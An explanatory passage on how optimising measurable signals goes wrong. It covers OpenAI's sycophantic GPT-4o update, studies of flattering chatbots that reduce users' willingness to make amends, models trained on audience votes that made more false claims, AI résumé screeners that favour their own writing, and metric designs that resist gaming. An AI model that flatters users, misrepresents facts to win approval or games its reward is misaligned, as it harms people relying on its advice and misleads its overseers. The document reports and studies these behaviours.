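OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It explained that training combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

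Changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If feedback makes up 20% of the reward, the honest answer wins 7.2 to 6.6. Raising the share to 25% leaves it ahead, 7.0 to 6.75, but a second increase of the same size, to 30%, makes the flattering answer win 6.9 to 6.8. Anyone who tested either change alone would have found nothing wrong, as with the separate pushes in Manheim's model.

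A developer trying only to make a chatbot friendlier could also make it more likely to agree with users' factual mistakes. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* a year later, reported this effect. The researchers asked the same questions with and without a mistaken belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is X", and measured sycophancy as the extra errors the model made when the belief was included.

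Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, the results of its offline tests mostly looked good. These tests use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness. In A/B tests, the few users who tried the update also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

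The company also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model. Some said this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the update because users in the trial had responded well.

The A/B tests were a weak check on the training because both used thumbs data. OpenAI lists thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the results it looks at in such tests. The expert testers used a different measurement, the only one that indicated the fault.

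OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the full release. By Sunday it was clear, as it had not been in the small trial, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some users, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. These measures bring in evidence other than approval. In its first account, however, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities.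 Both still depend on what users like. OpenAI does not say in either account how much weight thumbs feedback had in training, before or after the episode.

### Advice from a flattering model

The April update was flattering enough for many people to notice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how common and how harmful sycophancy is in more ordinary models. They tested 11, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families, and counted the answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned.

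On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models approved 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the community had found to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models approved, on average, 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the figures may not hold for their latest ones.

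Three experiments with 2,405 Americans measured the effects. In two, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either approving or disapproving.

People who talked to the approving chatbot were more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by about half a point. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

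Participants nevertheless preferred the approving replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source of these replies more and were 13% more willing to use it again. A company might use similar measures at successive stages, but all three favoured the version that made people less willing to repair their relationships. In this setting, a company could add more such measures and be no closer to noticing the error.

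One reason may be that people do not always recognise flattery. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants rated both kinds of chatbot equally objective. It gives the example of someone who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

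Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral answers as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. Their choice of human judges also matters, since close friends might be more or less supportive than strangers on a forum. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to questions from a reader named Meng, they accept that any single human comparison is imperfect because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants.

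*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Among 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues had asked people about their own conduct, so both results can be true, but the newer one suggests that a single flattering conversation does less harm than the original comparison implied.

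Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics the researchers chose because the user might be about to do something unwise. People with the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood than people with the neutral one. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks. But they rated their satisfaction with real social contact slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, on a measure the researchers had classed as exploratory. A company that judged the two chatbots by three weeks of user satisfaction, instead of by a single thumbs-up, would still have picked the flattering one.

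Offering a choice of personalities might not help much either. When 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it again, but they were about as sure of being in the right, and about as willing to make amends, as those who didn't. Both follow-up papers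 share authors with the original study, so neither is an independent replication.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies faced a version of this problem earlier. Their feeds typically rank posts by engagement, meaning the likes, replies, shares and viewing time that an algorithm predicts for each user. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking gives people what they say they want.

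In February 2023, researchers collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that the engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the unranked ones among political posts, by 0.18. The ranked posts expressed considerably more anger, and the political ones left readers with a worse opinion of the other side.

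Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political posts, then, the company's measure of approval conflicted with its users' considered opinion.

Milli and colleagues then reordered the posts by what people said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. The share of posts attacking those opponents hardly changed. Ranking by stated preferences corrected some of the errors of ranking by clicks, but it also favoured posts from the reader's own side. However, the researchers had only about 20 posts per person to reorder, while a company could choose from many more.

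A more recent audit suggests that some of the trouble comes from how the algorithm selects posts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They compared the values users said they held, such as tradition or concern for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted from among these tended slightly the other way, with a correlation of −0.15.

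Likes and reposts fitted people's values better than replies did, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts of the same kind and argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a likely explanation that still needs a causal test.

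Ranking may also change what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, people who want an audience have a reason to write more of them, and those posts then appear in unranked feeds too. Milli and colleagues note that their audit could not measure this because it compared the two feeds at a single moment. If writers had already adapted, the unranked posts were angrier than they would otherwise have been, and the audit understates the effect of ranking.

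### Models trained to win an audience

With AI, researchers can watch a writer adapt under controlled conditions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and voted on the messages. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning message. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought. They gave no reward for deception, and they instructed the models to stay truthful.

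A separate model checked the messages for false claims. The table shows results for the text-feedback variant. (The paper's abstract pairs the success of one training run with the harms of another for sales and elections, so its figures differ from these.)

| Setting and model | Votes won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
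| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Divisive campaign language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common, though the increases were mostly modest. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

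The results vary more than the paper's title suggests. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where it gained the most votes and its rate of false claims almost tripled. Llama also gained votes there, but it made fewer false claims than before. In sales, Qwen gained almost nothing but still misrepresented products more often. Misrepresentation was also so rare in the sales test that each change in its rate amounts to only about three or four pitches across 1,024 products.

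The audiences were simulated, and an AI audience may prefer things that people don't. El and Zou checked one case with human judges, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated 55.9%. The gain in approval can therefore carry over to people, but the experiment didn't test whether real buyers would have spotted the false claims or returned the products, because nobody received a product.

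### Whether users leave

Customers can react to a product once they receive it. Some users spoke up about the April 2025 update, and OpenAI thanked them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT, including one by a person who had been convinced by its flattery that a project would succeed. About 1.3% of the discussions reported a loss of trust, while about 10% expressed positive feelings about the behaviour. However, people who post about a chatbot are not typical users, and such data omit those who stop using it without posting.

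Social media provides better evidence that attention to long-term use can correct a short-term measure. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven large platforms, who agreed that ranking content using surveys as well as clicks can make people more likely to stay. In another study they cite, showing people fewer hostile political posts did not reduce how often they liked and shared content. A company can therefore sometimes serve its users better without hurting its business.

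Whether this works for chatbots depends on how many people trace a bad result back to the advice. Suppose flattery makes an extra four users in every 100 return next month, but also leads the chatbot to give 20 of the 100 harmful advice that an honest chatbot would not have given. If a quarter of those 20 later recognise the cause and half of these leave, the company loses 2.5 users and still gains 1.5 overall. If half of the 20 recognise the cause and the same share of them leave, it loses five users, one more than it gained.

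This gives some reason to expect more discipline in programming than in personal advice, because faulty code often fails at once and the person who asked for it can see why. The café owner may never learn what a better answer would have been. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations, which found sycophancy most often in relationship advice, where errors are hardest to trace. They also report that users can push a chatbot towards agreeing with them.

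There is little direct evidence on retention. The 13% difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments measures what people said they would do after one conversation. In the three-week study, about 84% of people in the chatbot groups completed all 12 conversations, and the rate did not differ significantly between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. But the researchers paid participants to come back, so this is weak evidence about customers who have to pay.

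Long use is also an ambiguous sign of success. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chat logs from people who had frequent and very long exchanges with chatbots. After the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who write such messages may already have been deeply involved. But a company that measured success by the number of messages would rate these conversations among its best.

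Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The choice experiment leaves more room for competition than this suggests, since 45% of participants preferred the neutral or the challenging chatbot, and a company could try to attract them as customers. But those participants could compare all three chatbots. Someone who uses only one has nothing to compare it with, and may mistake its agreement for an objective opinion.

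## When AI makes the measured signal cheap to produce

People often trust a score because a high one is hard to get. A cover letter written for one particular job, or a large amount of working code, used to take time and skill, so it was evidence of both. AI tools can now produce either in minutes. A high score can then stop being evidence of time and skill, even if the people who use it select the same way as before.

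### Why a signal has to be costly

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how people can reveal a quality that others cannot see. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *16.4 Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, his main condition is that sending the signal must cost some types of people less than others.

Suppose clients will pay a programmer $60 more for a job if they believe the programmer is good. Writing a tailored letter takes a good programmer $20 worth of time, because she quickly sees what the job involves, and takes a weaker one $80 worth. The good programmer gains $40 by writing a letter and the weaker one would lose $20, so only good programmers write them, and clients can rely on a letter as a sign that the programmer is good.

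An AI tool then cuts the cost of a letter to $2 for good programmers and $4 for weaker ones, and both start sending letters. If two-thirds of applicants are good, a letter now earns an average premium of $40, leaving good programmers $38 ahead and weaker ones $36 ahead. Anyone who sends no letter looks weak, so everyone keeps sending them, even though clients learn nothing from them. Letters still cost good programmers half as much, but this no longer separates the two groups because the premium exceeds both costs.

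Clients could respond by asking for sixteen tailored pages. These would cost a weaker programmer $64, which is more than the premium, so the signal would work again. But they would cost a good programmer $32, up from $20 before AI. Clients would also have to stop giving any credit for short letters, since a good programmer would otherwise do better with a short letter ($38) than with sixteen pages ($28).

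*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that both outcomes can occur in a more general model. AI may hide which applicants are able, or it may raise the standard so far that the extra work outweighs the time saved. The companies that sell the AI tools can profit from the higher standard, because if they improve their tools for weaker applicants, stronger applicants have to produce more to stand out and buy more assistance to do it.

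### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied application letters on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one addressed the details of the job. Letters that a freelancer had copied almost word for word from an earlier application got no credit for tailoring.

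The table compares letters sent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with those sent from late March 2024.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that raised the chance of being hired as much as a one-standard-deviation rise in tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of a completed job with a five-star rating, per point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | None |

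Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and did better work once hired, though the average application took only about a minute and a half. Letters written with the AI tool that the website introduced in April 2023 scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer tended to score lower. Letter scores varied more than before, but clients could no longer use the differences to tell who would do the job well.

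AI also changed the work that clients needed and what freelancers could do, so hiring records cannot isolate the effect of the letters. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to charge more, so they lost out when clients chose mainly on price. Records such as past ratings could not replace the letters, because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

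Clients in the simulation were hardly affected. They hired less able people, but wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for it. Freelancers bore most of the loss. If the real market works the same way, clients have little reason to pay for a better signal.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the AI tool using more than 5 million letters from the same website. Freelancers who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the client fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because clients could not tell which letters were written with it, so freelancers who still wrote every letter by hand lost part of the benefit of tailoring.

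Clients began to rely more on freelancers' reputation scores, whose correlation with being contacted rose by 22%. This makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. It also means that more depends on a score based on past reviews, and ratings on a similar marketplace had already become inflated. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or completed jobs, but they followed the market for only five months after the launch. The simulation predicted only 1.5% fewer hires, so most of the effect would be on who gets the work, which these totals don't measure.

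*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved job applicants' letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

### AI screeners that prefer AI writing

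Many employers now use language models to read applications, so the same model may write a résumé and judge it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools were common. Most models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

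The results were less consistent when models compared their own versions with those of other models. Telling a model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own writing over human writing by 17% to 63%. Companies have since replaced many of the models in this study, which included GPT-4o.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and assumed that every applicant uses AI. Eleven models each wrote letters for 500 candidate-job pairs, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the scoring models were given only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average and the least favoured lost 0.53. The two least favoured were small models that can run free on a laptop. An applicant's score may therefore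 partly reflect which AI tool they can afford.

The screeners tended to agree about which model had written the best letter. The researchers traced much of this agreement to features such as readability and how closely the text matched the job advertisement. Because these preferences are an error the screeners share, an applicant whose writing tool they rate poorly would be at a disadvantage with many employers at once.

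The effect was much smaller when screeners also saw the candidate's CV. The largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. Screeners agreed less about the best writer but still agreed strongly about who was qualified. In the worst combination of writing tools, weaker candidates displaced 1.8 of 25 well-qualified ones. This distortion is modest, but it adds to the loss of information that has already occurred in letters.

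Employers could ignore letters. In the theoretical model in Qian and Yu's *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), this is close to the best policy if applicants with similar records differ greatly in how easily they can manipulate what they submit. The letter then mostly measures skill at manipulation, as in Frankel and Kartik's model of gaming. Qian and Yu propose hiring people with strong records directly and letting some of the others compete through written material, which recovers most of what letters can still add.

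### More code, and what the counts leave out

Companies have long judged programmers by counts of code, which AI makes easy to raise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

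Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, though some of this rise may have had causes other than AI. A comparison of developers who had adopted AI with colleagues in the same month gave an estimated increase of about 46% due to AI.

The developers do not seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and new features and bug fixes both more than doubled. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks suggest that developers did produce more code but do not show how much that code was worth. The records also do not show whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had introduced.

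The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but reversals miss code that works today and will be hard to maintain later. Developers also can't reverse a faulty change until someone notices the fault, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The company's chosen metric measured the faster output but not this drop in review.

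Outside that company, 77.8% of the 239 respondents to a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that AI-written pull requests had left their projects with more to review. Respondents also described careless submissions from newcomers as a burden. Reviewers can no longer assume that a newcomer who submits a poor pull request has made an effort, as they could when writing one took hours.

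In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

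| Measure | Increase | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | Whether the program needed them |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | Whether anyone accepted the changes |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | Whether the changes were useful |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | Whether the developer finished anything |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times | How much each contains and whether anyone uses it |

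A company that counted commits would conclude that its programmers had almost tripled their output, while one that counted releases would see a gain of 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and this work, so neither easily replaces the other.

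If AI output and human work start at the same level and count equally at one stage, then with this elasticity, doubling the AI output raises the stage's total output by 21%. Unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%, because the extra code mostly waits for someone to deal with it.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Usage measures the goal better than any count of code, but these figures exclude software that companies write for themselves, which might provide much of the benefit.

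### Shops that write for AI assistants

Online sellers have a similar reason to use AI when shoppers ask an assistant to choose for them. A seller once had to persuade many buyers with different tastes, or pay people for fake reviews. If one assistant chooses for millions of people, a seller only needs wording that leads the assistant to pick its product, and a language model can write and test hundreds of versions at little cost.

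The hiring experiments give some reason to expect this to work. Pagan and colleagues also cite research by Laurito and others in which language models rated text written by other language models above human text in several kinds of decision. But the effect on shopping should depend on what else the assistant can see. In the hiring experiments, a CV greatly reduced the influence of the letter, and independent tests or records of returned goods might likewise reduce the influence of a product description.

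If all sellers rewrite their pages equally well, none gains, as in the rat race described earlier. If the sellers of worse products are better at rewriting, shoppers lose too.

### Papers, reviewers and the limits of checking

Authors can use AI to write more papers for scientific journals and conferences, and reviewers can use it to write their reports. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models what happens when submissions exceed the capacity to check them.

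In their model, reviewers properly check a paper with probability q and otherwise judge it by signs such as polish or small improvements on a benchmark. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is

1/√(1 + (1 − q)² × r),

where r is the variance of the errors in these superficial judgements divided by the variance of true value.

Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 papers a year and r is 1. The correlation is perfect with 1,000 submissions, but falls to 0.89 with 2,000 and 0.80 with 4,000. The formula assumes that every paper gets a blend of careful and superficial judgement. If reviewers instead check some papers fully and others not at all, (1 − q) replaces (1 − q)², and the correlations drop to 0.82 with 2,000 submissions and 0.76 with 4,000.

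Authors' incentives can change more abruptly than these correlations. Suppose the first hour of careful research adds 1 point to a paper's score, later hours add less, and an hour of polishing adds 1.5 points if nobody checks the paper and nothing if someone does. When reviewers check half of all papers, polishing adds 0.75 points on average, so some careful research is worthwhile. When they check a quarter, polishing adds about 1.13 points on average, and an author who cares only about the score does no careful research. AI worsens the problem by making polishing more productive. Authors who want their results to be true would resist this shift for longer, as they did in Braganza's model of competition.

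You et al. argue that a tool that imitates reviewers would add scores without adding checks. They cite a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which authors used an AI assistant to check whether their papers met the conference's requirements. Papers complied better, but authors could also get past the assistant by inventing justifications.

### When AI makes checking cheaper

AI could also do some of the checking. You et al. recommend using it to test whether a paper's code matches its description and to search for errors, producing evidence that people can inspect. If such tools let reviewers check 4,000 papers a year instead of 1,000, the correlation in the example would return to 1, and authors would have good reason to do careful research again.

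Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) are less hopeful in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect the cost of producing work to keep falling with the price of computing, while the cost of checking it stays tied to human time and experience. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems may overlook the same problems. The research on correlated errors described earlier supports this concern.

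How much AI helps with checking depends on the kind of check. A model that judges from a letter whether the writer sounds competent is relying on evidence that AI has made easy to produce. Good writing cannot change the outcome of running a program on new inputs or recalculating a paper's results from its data. AI can make these checks easier to run without having to judge the text.

On Freelancer.com, a coding job in the later period attracted about 63 applications and paid the winner $108 on average. If a short supervised test cost the client $20 per applicant to set and mark, testing everyone would cost $1,260, far more than the job paid. If AI reduced the cost per applicant to 50 cents, testing everyone would cost about $32.

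But more testing does not always give employers more information. In Vaccari's model, an AI company may respond to a moderate increase in testing by switching from serving stronger applicants to helping weaker ones imitate them. This problem disappears once the tests are demanding enough to deter weaker applicants by themselves. The letter then no longer affects who is hired, so applicants have no reason to pay for help with it.

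## Designing metrics that many parties will optimise

A client who sets a demanding test controls everything that depends on it, but someone who wants to repair a shared score usually controls only part of the reward for gaming it, and the other users may keep using it as before. Some remedies still help a user who acts alone, while others work only if the score's publisher or most of its users take part.

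### Giving the score less weight

In the earlier model of gaming, each user of the score keeps adjusting the weight they give it to fit the latest data. Frankel and Kartik show that a user does better by committing in advance to a lower weight, because people then have less reason to game the score.

In the earlier example with one user, the score is q + b × g, where q is quality, g is gaming ability and b is the weight. The user predicts quality as b times the score, so the mean squared error is

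(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The first part of the error comes from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second from gaming. The error is 0.32 at the usual weight of 0.68 and reaches its minimum of 0.29 at a weight of 0.59.

Cutting the weight slightly below 0.68 does almost no direct harm, because 0.68 fits the current data best and nearby weights fit nearly as well. But the cut immediately reduces gaming, which makes the score more informative. Once people have adjusted to a weight of 0.59, their scores are informative enough to justify a weight of 0.74. Raising the weight would bring the gaming back, so the commitment to 0.59 needs to be enforced, for example by a law or a contract.

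If quality and gaming ability are unrelated, a single user's best weight is at least about 79% of the usual weight. Commitment can help much more when the best gamers have the lowest quality. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which a user without commitment predicts barely better than if they ignored the score, while a user with commitment predicts almost perfectly.

With several users, the gaming depends on the sum of their weights, B, so a user with weight b has an error of (1 − b)² + b² × B². The table extends the earlier example to this case.

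| Users | Error without commitment | Each commits separately | All commit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.461 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.792 | 0.771 |

When users commit separately, each chooses the weight that is best for itself, given the others' choices. Two users get most of the possible benefit this way, but ten get less than a third of it. Each user ignores how its own restraint improves everyone else's predictions.

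Restraint is therefore partly a public good, because it also benefits those who don't contribute to it. If only one of two users commits to restraint and the other keeps adjusting its weight to the data, the first can lower its own error from 0.500 to 0.492 at best. The second user's error falls to 0.483, because it gets a cleaner score and still makes full use of it. Frankel and Kartik observe that a bank that held back alone would put itself at a disadvantage to its competitors, and they suggest government intervention as one solution. The people being scored would also gain, since the total burden of gaming falls by 30% when two users commit together.

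A score's publisher can impose this restraint by leaving out the parts of the score that are easiest to game, or by giving them less weight, because users cannot undo that choice. Ball models how a publisher should make it. Shrinking all the scores would not work, because users would scale them up again.

### Estimating how people will game the score

To decide which parts of a metric should count for less, a designer needs to know how easily people can change each one. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app imitated those of Kenyan lenders that set credit limits based on how people use their phones. Gaming is a problem for such lenders. One fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day.

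The app first recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. In later weeks it paid them to change one randomly chosen habit, for example by offering 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their habits twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

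The researchers used these responses to estimate c for each habit, a measure of how quickly further changes become burdensome. A reward of b per action changes the habit by b/c. A standard statistical rule for guessing who had a high income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Since c was 0.035 for texts, this would lead people to send about 11 fewer a week. The same rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, but c was 0.48 for calls, so people would make only about 1.3 more a week.

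The adjusted rule minimised the error expected after people had responded to it. It cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents but the payment for calls only to 0.542 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

In the final stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had some characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly varied which rule the app used and whether people could see it. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics.

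| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people could see the rules, the adjusted rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference. Compared with keeping the standard rule undisclosed, disclosing it raised error by 23%, while switching to the adjusted rule and disclosing it raised error by 9.3%.

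The benefit was less certain for individual characteristics. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily have been due to chance. Phone use was also a poor guide to income and intelligence to begin with, explaining about 3% of the variation in each. The researchers' model predicted the adjusted rule's error well, but its prediction of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule was much higher than the actual error.

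Many companies instead refit their rules whenever predictions get worse. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, simulated this approach. The squared error was 3,961 when people gamed the original rule, 626 after one refit, 8.4 after two and 2.1 after 100. The adjusted rule had an error of 1.9 without any refits. But when the designer overestimated how hard gaming was by a factor of two, the adjusted rule's error was 10.8, worse than after two refits. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, refitting matched the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

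The app in Kenya also had the advantage of controlling the whole reward. A designer who shares a score with others must estimate the response to everyone's rewards combined. If two users in the earlier example each assume they are alone and commit to 0.59, each expects an error of 0.29 but gets 0.65, which is worse than the 0.50 they would get without any commitment.

### Hiding or randomising the criteria

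If people know exactly what a score rewards, they can put all their effort into the easiest part of it. Suppose a school pays a teacher for pupils' progress in either maths or reading, and each extra hour of teaching the chosen subject earns £100. A teacher with ten extra hours who knows that maths counts will spend them all on maths. If the school instead tosses a coin to choose the subject after the teaching is done, ten hours of maths earns £1,000 or nothing, while five hours of each subject earns £500 for certain. Both options earn £500 on average, so only a teacher who dislikes risk has a reason to split the time.

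Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when uncertainty about the pay formula is worthwhile. In their model, a worker knows which of two tasks they find easier, but the employer does not. Published pay rates cannot get every worker to put effort into both tasks, even if the employer offers a choice of contracts. Choosing at random between two pay formulas can achieve this, but the worker bears more risk and so wants higher pay. Published rates are better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker is not risk-averse enough to divide their effort, or if the employer has little need for both tasks.

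Some scorers have responded to gaming by revealing less about their methods. American law schools have cut full-time student numbers to raise their median entrance scores and have created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. According to Ederer and colleagues, *U.S. News*, which ranks the schools, said it would no longer disclose its full method.

Hiding the rules limited gaming in Kenya. When people could see the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, and 61% went in the opposite direction when they could not. But the participants had little time to discover hidden rules, whereas a business that depends on a score can keep experimenting.

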